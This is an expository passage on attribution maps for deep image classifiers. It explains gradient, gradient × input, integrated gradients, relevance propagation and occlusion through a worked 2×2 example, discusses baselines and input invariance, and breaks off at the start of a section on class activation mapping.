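# Attribution maps as explanations of deep network predictions

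## What an attribution map is and why it has the input's shape

An attribution map explains one prediction of a deep neural network by giving every element of the input a number for how much it mattered. If the input is a photograph, each pixel gets a number, and the numbers keep the arrangement of the pixels. A person can therefore lay them over the photograph as colours and see which parts of the scene scored highest. Researchers have used these maps mainly on image classifiers, but the same idea works for text and tables of data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count this kind of scoring among the main ways people now deal with complex predictive models, and report that dozens of methods have been proposed over the last decade.

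People often want such a map because they suspect that a classifier relies on a shortcut. A classifier can do well on its test images for a bad reason, and its accuracy alone will not reveal this. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe a prominent case from 2019, in which an image classifier had learned to tell horses from cars. A map of one of its predictions gave high scores to a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. The researchers who made the map concluded that the classifier relied on the watermark. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the map contains.

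### The input, the class score and the request

An image classifier receives an array of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes the usual convention, in which a colour image has a height, a width and three colour channels, pixels are counted from the top left corner, and every entry in an 8-bit image lies between 0 and 255. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An input element is any unit of the input that can receive a score, such as a single colour value, a whole pixel, a column of a table, or a token (a word or piece of a word that a language model takes as one unit).

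The network uses the 150,528 numbers to compute a class score for each class it knows. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented some of the earliest maps of this kind, using a network that had learned from 1.2 million labelled images and returned 1,000 scores. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Classifiers usually turn the raw scores, or logits, into probabilities with a last step called softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

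An attribution map can explain either the raw score for a class or its softmax probability, and *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, allows both. The probability of "greyhound" rises when the raw score for "greyhound" rises, but also when the raw score for another breed falls. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason in a related task, synthesizing a typical image for a class. In an attribution map of the probability, a patch of fur can receive a high score for "greyhound" merely because it lowers the raw score for another breed.

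After a network is trained and its weights are fixed, someone picks one input and one class score and asks, in the words of Sarpong and Commey, "which features mattered, and by how much?" The answer is local, so an explanation for one photograph of a greyhound supports no claim about the next. It is also post hoc, which means that it takes the network as it stands. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contrasts this with building a model whose structure people can interpret directly, and adds that post hoc explanation offers a functional understanding, which covers how the output depends on the input but not the mechanism in between.

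### One score for each element, kept in its place

An input element's attribution is a score for its contribution to one class score. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "attribution map" for the attributions of all input features arranged in the shape of the input sample. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, express the same idea as a function, E: ℝᵈ → ℝᵈ, which takes an input of d numbers and returns an object of the same shape. The result also depends on the network and the class, which this notation omits, so changing either generally produces a different map for the same photograph.

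The output has d numbers because it gives one for how much each input element mattered. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) starts from the simplest case, a linear classifier, in which each class has a weight for every pixel and the class score is the sum of weight times pixel value. For example, a grey image of four pixels might have values 0 and 200 in the top row and 100 and 50 in the bottom row, and the weights for some class might be 0.5 and 0.01 in the top row and −0.02 and 0.04 in the bottom row. The products are then 0 and 2 in the top row and −2 and 2 in the bottom row, and they add up to a class score of 2. Each product is the attribution of one pixel, so the four products, arranged in the same two rows of two, form a map with the shape of the image.

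A deep network has no such ready-made terms, because its layers mix the pixels many times before producing a score. Methods therefore replace the products with different quantities. Some measure how fast the class score changes with each element, while others divide the score, or its difference from the score of a reference input, among the elements. Both kinds of method give one value per element.

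The attributions must also be arranged in the input's shape. A computation may return all 150,528 of them as one long list, which then has to be put back into rows and columns. Simonyan and colleagues write this step out for a grey image. The entry at row i and column j of their map M is the absolute value of list entry number h(i, j), where h gives the list position for each place in the image. The rearrangement does not depend on what the network has learned and leaves the numbers unchanged, so a program that has h can work with either arrangement.

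A person can read attributions much more easily from a map than from a list. Suppose entry 75,000 of the list has a very high attribution. If the list goes through the picture row by row, with the three colour values of each pixel side by side and the count starting at zero, that entry is the red value in row 111, column 136, close to the middle of the picture. Few people could work this out in their heads, and nobody could do it for thousands of entries at once and then notice that the high ones all lie along the edge of an ear. On the map, a person can see where the high values are and that they follow the ear.

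For a bank's table with ten columns, a list of ten scores is readable because the columns have names, such as "income" and "age", and their order hardly matters. But the red value in row 111 is identified only by its position, and it means very little alone. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) notes that a token in language typically carries some meaning by itself, while a pixel gets its meaning mainly from the pixels around it. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) gives the spatial structure of images as the reason for drawing the scores on top of the photograph.

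The map contains only numbers. A viewer recognises the ear in the photograph and can match it to the scores in the same place because the map and the photograph have the same shape. The shared shape therefore helps only when people can understand the input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* requires an explanation's features to come from a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text, which excludes abstract vector spaces. If a network takes 512 unlabelled numbers from another program, its attribution map still has the input's shape but is of little use to a human reader.

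Some methods meet the definition only loosely because they compute scores on a grid much coarser than the image and then enlarge the result. This is why *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter on attribution methods, requires an explanation that has the size of the image "or at least can be meaningfully projected onto it".

### Counting maps and counting numbers

Each attribution belongs to one class score, so a network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 attribution maps for every photograph, or about 150 million attribution scores. The maps can differ a great deal. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* shows this with handwritten digits. In the map for the class "3", nearly all the pixels of a drawn 3 are red, the colour for evidence in favour, and each of the other digits has a separate map of the same image.

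In practice people look at one map or a few. Simonyan and colleagues drew theirs for the highest-scoring class. For a competition in locating objects, they repeated the procedure for each of the five highest-scoring classes, which gave five maps and five proposed outlines per image. The highest-scoring class is not always the right one. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that a network classified as an eel, with a probability of 70%, and the accompanying maps are for "eel". A reader who doesn't know this could think they show how the network recognises an octopus, so a published map needs its class written next to it.

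The full set of attributions for a colour photograph has three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel. Researchers usually merge the three into one before displaying the map, for instance by keeping the largest magnitude or by averaging, which reduces 150,528 scores to 50,176. The displayed map keeps the photograph's height and width but has only one channel.

### Explanations with a different shape

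Many explanations of a prediction do not have the input's shape. One systematic review, *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, sorts explanation methods by the form of their output. If a network labels a photograph "zebra", one explanation could be the sentence "because the animal has stripes". That sentence may be true of the network, but it has no rows or columns, so it cannot be laid over the photograph.

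In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) propose a form of explanation between a sentence and a map. They object that image classifiers work on low-level features, whereas people think in concepts. Their method lets the user choose a concept, such as stripes, and returns a number for how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to it. This number is far easier to state than 150,528 attributions, but the user must think of the concept beforehand, and the number does not identify a location in the picture.

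Training data attribution instead traces a prediction of "zebra" to the examples the network learned from. It gives every training example one score, positive if the example supported the prediction and negative if it opposed it, so the result is as long as the training set, whatever the size of the photograph. Bacha and George point out that a map may highlight a striped region without indicating whether the network learned the stripes from zebras or from something else, while a score for a training image does not show which part of that image was influential.

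Their remedy is to compute how strongly a training image influenced a prediction, then attribute that influence to the training image's pixels. The resulting map has the shape of the training image and changes with the prediction being studied. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the person's region had the most influence on a test image labelled "person", and the dog's region had the most influence on one labelled "dog".

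An explanation has the shape of whatever receives the scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, notes that researchers also apply the same techniques to a network's internal layers, in which case the array takes the shape of the layer.

An image-shaped output is not always an attribution map. Simonyan and colleagues produced attribution maps and a second kind of picture. To make the second kind, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step until the score for a chosen class was high, with a penalty that kept the pixel values small. The resulting images have as many pixels as a photograph and show several fragments of the class in one frame. They do not explain a particular prediction, because no photograph went in, and their pixel values are colours rather than scores for the pixels of an input image.

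### The scores, the picture and the conclusion

People often use "the map" to mean any of three things: the array of scores, the coloured picture made from it, or what a viewer takes the picture to show. The distinction matters because the same scores can be drawn as different pictures, and viewers can interpret the same picture differently.

The same attribution array can be drawn as very different pictures. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their scores to run from −1 to 1, then drew them in two ways. One version dropped the signs, so an element that raised the class score looked as bright as one that lowered it by the same amount. The other kept the signs and showed positive and negative scores in different colours. Some methods guarantee that the attributions add up to the class score minus the score of a reference input, but nobody can check that sum from a rescaled picture. Adebayo and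 colleagues mention this loss and argue that it does not affect how people perceive the images.

Conversely, different arrays can produce pictures that look alike. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps from several methods. Yet for some of these methods, the ranking of the new signed scores had almost no correlation with the ranking of the old ones.

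A viewer still has to interpret an attribution map, and a good picture does not guarantee that the interpretation is right. *Saliency Maps* describes an image of a bowl of ramen that a network correctly labelled "soup bowl". One method marked the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another marked the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the ingredients, or on the shape of the bowl together with some of them. Both readings are sensible, and the chapter concludes that we do not know which is right. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) distinguish two qualities that viewers easily confuse. A map is plausible if it makes sense to a human observer, and faithful if the pixels it marks as important are important to the network. A map that falls neatly on the object is plausible, but that is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

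High scores on a watermark, like the one in the horse and car case, are not enough to conclude that a network learned it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version had learned the shortcut, since their score on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The maps marked the watermark for these networks, but also for the others, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that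 area, while the watermark's link to the class during training explained at most 3%.

This can happen even if the scores are correct. An unfamiliar watermark may well disturb a network's class score for a photograph, and the networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when half the test images had one. A high attribution on the watermark could therefore accurately reflect its effect on the score for that photograph. But whether a network learned to use watermarks as a sign of dogs depends on its training, and a viewer who saw only the bright patch could not have told which of the three networks had done so.

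## How each input element gets its score and what the score measures

Researchers compute attribution scores in several ways, and the method determines what a high score means. A high score on a watermark, for example, can mean that the class score is sensitive to slight changes in those pixels, or that covering them would lower the class score. Either can be true without the other.

The differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to check by hand. Take a grey image with two rows and two columns, and with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. The top row holds 0.8 and 0.5 and the bottom row 0.2 and 0, so x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0). A very small network computes this class score:

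f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5x₃ − x₄

The first term is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of image classifiers. It adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, here −1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For this image the sum is 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, so the unit is on. Pixel 3 adds another 0.1 and the black pixel 4 subtracts nothing, which makes the class score 1.2. An entirely black image has a class score of 0, because the unit's sum is −1 and it is off.

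### The gradient

The gradient of the class score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input element. Each derivative, called the element's sensitivity, is how fast the class score changes when that element changes slightly and the others stay fixed. When the unit is on, the example's class score equals 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ − x₄ − 1, so the gradient is (2, 1, 0.5, −1).

A program computes the derivatives of a deep network by backpropagation, because nobody can read them off a formula like this. It first runs the network on the image and records which units are on. Then it works backwards from the class score with the chain rule. To find a unit's derivative, it looks at the later units that this unit feeds into, multiplies each one's derivative by the connecting weight, and adds up the results. Later units that are off add nothing to the sum. The program repeats this layer by layer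 until it reaches the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. A single backward pass produces all 150,528 derivatives for a colour photograph of the usual size.

Explaining a single classification in this way predates current image classifiers. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines the explanation of a data point as the gradient of a class probability at that point, which has one entry for each feature. With two classes, the sign of an entry shows whether the probability of the positive class rises or falls as that feature increases, and the absolute value shows how strongly.

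One of their demonstrations used four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers to separate the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. Their classifier gave only labels, not probabilities, so they fitted a smooth probability model to its answers and took the gradient of that model. The task put the other two species in the same class, but their explanations differed. *Iris setosa* was not *versicolor* because its petals were too small, while *Iris virginica* was ruled out because its petals were too large. A single ranking of the four measurements for the whole class would have hidden this difference.

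Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to deep image classifiers to score each pixel. They reasoned from linear models, in which a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. They also interpreted a large derivative as a sign that a small change to the pixel would affect the class score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about photographs and does not follow from the calculation.

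Their maps show absolute values, so the example's map would be (2, 1, 0.5, 1). Pixels 2 and 4 get equal scores, although brightening pixel 2 raises the class score and brightening pixel 4 lowers it.

The gradient also depends very little on how bright the pixels are. Every image that turns the example's unit on has the gradient (2, 1, 0.5, −1), whether its class score is 1.2 or 2. The gradient describes how the class score would change if someone changed the image slightly, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at the current score.

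The gradient can miss an important input when the class score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-pixel function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the class score comes entirely from x. A network that is already certain of its answer can behave the same way, because slightly more or less of the decisive evidence doesn't change the class score.

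### Gradient × input

A simple way to include the pixel values again is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel. In the example, this gives (2 × 0.8, 1 × 0.5, 0.5 × 0.2, −1 × 0) = (1.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0). For a linear classifier, each derivative is a weight, so these products add up to the class score, apart from any bias.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate assumes that the class score keeps falling at its present rate as the pixel dims to black. For pixel 1, the estimated drop is 1.6 but the real drop is 1.1, because the unit switches off when the pixel has dimmed to 0.25 and further dimming has no effect.

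The four scores add up to 2.2, but the class score is 1.2. The difference comes from the unit's bias of −1, which belongs to no pixel. Pixel 1's score of 1.6 is larger than the class score, so it can't be read as pixel 1's share of that score.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), a later paper in the same line of work, says that gradient × input is often preferable to the gradient alone because it uses the sign and strength of the input. But it notes that the method still fails where the class score has levelled off, because a derivative of 0 makes the product 0. Shrikumar and colleagues had already seen this failure with DNA. They trained a network to recognise sequences of 200 letters that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On a correctly recognised sequence, gradient × input missed GATA completely. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares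 the activity of every unit with its activity on a reference input, gave both patterns high scores. They were testing their own method and show the comparison for only one sequence, but the failure is what we would expect from the mathematics.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to collect the gradient along a whole path instead of at the image alone. The path starts at a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It runs in a straight line to the actual image x, so with a black baseline the picture gradually brightens from black to its normal appearance. The attribution of element i is

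IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. The integral is the average derivative along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that the element travels.

In the example with a black baseline, the image at fraction α is αx and the unit's sum is 2.1α − 1. The unit turns on at α = 1/2.1, about 0.476, and stays on for the remaining 52.4% of the path. Pixel 1 has a derivative of 0 before that point and 2 after it, so its average derivative is about 1.048. Multiplying this by the pixel's value, 0.8, gives a score of 0.838. Pixel 2 gets 0.262 in the same way. Pixels 3 and 4 do not feed into the unit, so their derivatives are constant and their scores are 0.1 and 0. The map is (0.838, 0.262, 0.1, 0), and this time the scores add up to 1.2.

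That they do so is a general property called completeness: the attributions add up to the class score minus the baseline's class score. The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the class score at fraction α of the path. By the chain rule, its derivative is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which equals f(x) − f(x′). The proof works only if the class score is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of networks built from ReLUs.

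A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the path. With 20 points, the example's unit is on at 11 of them, and the scores add up to 1.255, which is 4.6% too high. With 300 points, the error is about 0.5%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend using completeness to check the total, which isn't possible with the plain gradient, and adding points if it is off.

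It also makes sums of scores over parts of an input meaningful. For a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the class score and all other pairs −3%. A sum of absolute gradients over the same pairs could not be interpreted this way. Contribution here means the share of the class score, or of its difference from the baseline's score, that a computation assigns to an element.

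But completeness does not determine what each element's share should be, so a complete map can still be misleading. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a linear classifier. Dividing the class score in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives shares that add up to the score. However, every share then has the same sign as the score, even for inputs whose terms have the opposite sign.

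### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in the same paper, divides up the class score without using derivatives. It starts with the entire class score at the output and passes it back through the layers to the pixels. The amount a unit holds is its relevance. The guiding principle is that every layer should hold the same total, so that the pixels' scores add up to f(x). A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it.

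Their simplest rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input sent forward. If input i has activation aᵢ and reaches unit j through weight wᵢⱼ, it sent zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and it receives back

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the unit's full sum, including the bias. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each.

In the example, the class score of 1.2 is the sum of 1.1 from the ReLU, 0.1 from pixel 3 and 0 from pixel 4, so these are their relevances. The ReLU's relevance is then divided between pixels 1 and 2. Its full sum zⱼ is also 1.1, so pixel 1 gets (1.6/1.1) × 1.1 = 1.6 and pixel 2 gets 0.5. The resulting map, (1.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0), is the same as that of gradient × input. The ReLU received a relevance of 1.1 but passed on 2.1. Bach and colleagues attribute such gaps to the bias, which they say absorbs or injects relevance.

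The match with gradient × input is no coincidence, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed. When a ReLU is on, its activation aⱼ equals its sum zⱼ, so the relevance of an input i is

Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (Rⱼ / aⱼ)

Here the ratio of relevance to activation in one layer is a weighted sum of the same ratios in the layer above. Backpropagation computes derivatives by the same recursion, and inactive units pass nothing back in either computation. At the output, relevance is the class score itself, so the ratio and the derivative are both 1. The ratio therefore equals the derivative at every unit, and the relevance of each pixel is its derivative times its value. This result holds for ReLU networks when propagation starts from a raw class score, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) still relies on it to treat the two methods as one.

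Leaving the bias out of the denominator divides the unit's 1.1 between the pixels in the proportion 1.6 to 0.5, so their scores sum to 1.1. Pixel 1 gets (1.6/2.1) × 1.1 = 0.838 and pixel 2 gets 0.262, the same as with integrated gradients from black. The two methods agree here because the unit is off for a black image, and the fraction of the path on which it is on, 1.1/2.1, equals the factor by which the rule scales each pixel's contribution. With a positive bias, the unit would already be on at the baseline and the methods would disagree.

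Bach and colleagues also consider dividing the bias equally among the inputs of a linear classifier. Applied to the example's ReLU, this would subtract 0.5 from each of its two inputs, leaving pixel 1 with 1.1 and pixel 2 with 0, even though pixel 2 sent a positive amount forward.

The basic rule can also produce enormous shares when zⱼ is close to 0. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. The other handles positive and negative inputs separately and weights them with two factors, α and β, that add up to 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 drops all negative shares.

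Users often combine such rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks that classify tissue images, used the ε rule with ε = 1 in the last layer and the α and β rule in the convolutional layers. Its maps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. Reproducing a relevance map requires knowing the rule used in each layer, because the method's name alone does not determine the scores.

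Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that two networks can compute the same function and still get different relevance maps. Their example has two inputs and these two networks:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 that output is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the scores 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Relevance propagation with the bias left out gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the network on the first line but 2 and −1 for the one on the second, because the bias is in a different layer. This difference is a defect if the scores are meant to show how the output depends on the input, since that dependence is the same in both networks. It is less clearly a defect if they are meant to show how a particular network divides the computation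 among its layers.

### Occlusion

The most direct way to test whether part of an image matters is to cover it and run the network again. To find out whether a network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and at some of those positions the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the network was most sensitive to a wheel.

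Their map shows the remaining probability, so the important places have low values. It is more common to subtract the new class score from the original one, which makes the important places high:

Oᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with element i replaced)

Blacking out one pixel at a time in the example gives scores of (1.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0). Without pixel 1, the ReLU's sum is 0.5 − 1, so the unit's output falls from 1.1 to 0. Without pixel 2, the sum is 0.6, a drop of 0.5. Each score is the actual difference in output between running the network with the pixel and without it. Gradient × input overestimated the effect of removing pixel 1 by 0.5.

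The occlusion scores add up to 1.7, more than the class score, because pixels 1 and 2 support the same unit. Blacking out both removes 1.1 from the class score, but their separate scores add up to 1.6. Occlusion scores can also add up to less than the class score. If the class score were the larger of two pixel values and both were 1, blacking out either one alone would change nothing, so both would score 0 although the class score was 1. Two copies of the same watermark could both score 0 for the same reason.

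One can make the scores add up to the total drop by removing the pixels one after another and averaging each pixel's drop over all possible orders. If pixel 1 is removed before pixel 2, it accounts for a drop of 1.1 and pixel 2 for none. If pixel 2 is removed before pixel 1, it accounts for 0.5 and pixel 1 for the other 0.6. The averages are 0.85 and 0.25, and with pixel 3's 0.1 the total is again 1.2. Economists have used this rule, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley, to divide shared costs.

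The averages are close to the integrated gradients of 0.838 and 0.262, but for other functions the two methods differ much more. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while the averaging rule divides the change equally between the two inputs. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

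The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Covering each pixel of a 224 × 224 image in turn takes 50,176 runs of the network, and averaging over all orders is infeasible for images. A gradient takes one backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus's square is much larger than a pixel, so it needs fewer runs but gives a coarser map. Related methods cover many random parts of the image at once.

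Another difficulty with occlusion is that a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in most training sets. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that when a test alters pixels, the class score may fall simply because the network has never seen such an image. A drop in the score can therefore combine the effect of hiding the dog's face with the effect of adding an unfamiliar grey square, and the size of the drop does not show how much each contributed.

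### Black pixels and the choice of baseline

Pixel 4 of the example has a derivative of −1, as large in absolute value as pixel 2's, so the class score is sensitive to it: brightening the pixel would lower the class score. Yet pixel 4 scores 0 in every computation after the plain gradient, because these computations measure contribution as a difference from black and the pixel is already black. In integrated gradients, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 − 0, and in occlusion, replacing black with black changes nothing. Any black pixel therefore scores 0 against a black baseline, regardless of how the network uses it.

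This matters whenever darkness is part of the evidence. If pixel 4 were white, the example's class score would be 0.2 instead of 1.2, so one can reasonably say that its blackness adds 1 to the score. A network might likewise recognise a penguin by its black back, and a map with a black baseline would give the darkest parts of the back almost no attribution.

A handwritten 4 differs from a 9 partly because it lacks the stroke that would close the top. Bach and colleagues' relevance maps gave the blank area at the top strong positive scores for "4" and negative scores for "9". They had coded blank paper as −1 and ink as 1 so that the network would use both as evidence. If blank paper had been coded as 0, their propagation rule would have given it no relevance.

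Changing the baseline can change which pixels score highest and which count against the class. In the example, a white image has a class score of 1.5. Integrated gradients from white to x give (−0.4, −0.5, −0.4, 1), which add up to 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, as completeness requires. Pixel 4 now has the highest score, and pixel 1 counts against the class. A mid-grey baseline, with every pixel at 0.5, gives (0.6, 0, −0.15, 0.5). Pixel 2 drops to 0 because it is exactly that grey.

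None of these maps contains an error. Scores computed from a black baseline measure what the light in the image adds to the class score, and scores computed from a white baseline measure what its darkness adds or takes away. A reader has to know the baseline to tell which of these a map shows.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a class score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing the class score among the input elements. They say the baseline should also carry no signal. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map. For images they suggest a black baseline, though they acknowledge that random noise would also qualify. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. They justify this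 by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

### Shifting the input

Gradient × input has no explicit baseline, but multiplying by the input makes 0 the implicit baseline. The colour that 0 represents depends on how the images were preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues and Zeiler and Fergus subtracted an average from their training images, so an input of 0 to their networks represents an average colour, not black.

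Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this dependence in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. Instead of training the second network, they kept the first one's weights and changed only the biases of the first layer, from b to b − wᵀm, where w is a unit's weights and m is the shift. This cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients for every digit. Both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.

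Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same map for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance. The plain gradient met it, but gradient × input, relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. Integrated gradients met it when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in that version of the data.

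In the 2 × 2 example, the shifted image is (−0.2, −0.5, −0.8, −1) and the gradient is still (2, 1, 0.5, −1), so gradient × input changes from (1.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0) to (−0.4, −0.5, −0.4, 1). The new values are the integrated gradients from a white baseline in the original coding, because white now has the value 0. The shift has therefore changed the baseline without anyone choosing to change it.

The shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to all the digits and adjusted the biases to cancel it. Integrated gradients now failed with the black baseline too, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They then computed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, small enough to leave the digit visible. Gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients all produced maps that showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. The plain gradient does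 not change under any such shift, because the two networks always have the same gradients. Of the tested methods that divide up the class score, only one withstood every shift. It derives its reference point from how pixel values vary together across the data, and adding the same shift to every image does not affect that variation.

The experiment uses small networks and simple digits, but its main result follows from algebra and would hold for larger networks with the same kind of first layer. The paper's title is harsher than the result requires. Adding the checkerboard or the cat to the baseline as well leaves x − x′ and all the gradients along the path unchanged, so integrated gradients give the original map. The maps went wrong because the baseline no longer represented the same picture. But only someone who knows about the shift can make this correction, and a person who receives a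 finished network and a zero baseline from a software library may not know about it. A cat in the map of a digit is easy to spot, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion in a sound or language model could go unnoticed.

The table compares the computations. The example scores use a black baseline wherever the computation needs one.

| Computation | Scores in the example | What a score of 0 means | What the sign means | Do the scores add up? |
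|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1, 0.5, −1) | A slight change to the element leaves the class score unchanged | Positive: the class score rises when the element's value rises. The sign disappears if the map shows absolute values | No |
| Gradient × input | (1.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | The derivative is 0 or the element's value is 0 | Positive: by a linear estimate, setting the element to 0 would lower the class score | To the class score in ReLU networks without biases, otherwise generally not (here 2.2) |
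| Integrated gradients | (0.838, 0.262, 0.1, 0) | The element equals the baseline, or its derivatives along the path are 0 or cancel out | Positive: the element's change from the baseline raised the class score along the path | Yes, to the class score minus the baseline's class score |
| Relevance propagation, bias in the denominator | (1.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | The element's value is 0, or the relevance passed to it is 0 or cancels out | Positive: evidence for the class. Negative: evidence against it | Only if the biases absorb or inject nothing overall (here 2.2) |
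| Relevance propagation, bias left out | (0.838, 0.262, 0.1, 0) | The same as with the bias in the denominator | The same as with the bias in the denominator | Yes, to the class score, if no denominator is 0 and no ε absorbs relevance |
| Occlusion | (1.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | Replacing the element leaves the class score unchanged | Positive: the class score falls when the element is replaced | Generally not, because elements can share or duplicate an effect (here 1.7) |

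## Maps computed on a coarse grid and enlarged to the input's size

Many attribution maps have as many pixels as the photograph but are computed from far fewer scores. The method gives one score to each cell of a small grid, often 7 × 7, and then the grid is enlarged to the photograph's size. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, 49 scores become 50,176 pixel values, and each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Viewers can't tell from the enlarged map alone how few scores went into it.

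### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The best-known coarse maps come from the last layers of convolutional networks. These networks move small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. The grids shrink through the network, so the last convolutional layer typically has hundreds of feature maps of only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells.

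Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned these grids into a method called class activation mapping, or CAM. Their networks end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with the average of its cells, and a linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the products. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z is the number of cells and wₖ is the weight, the class score is

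f(x) = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

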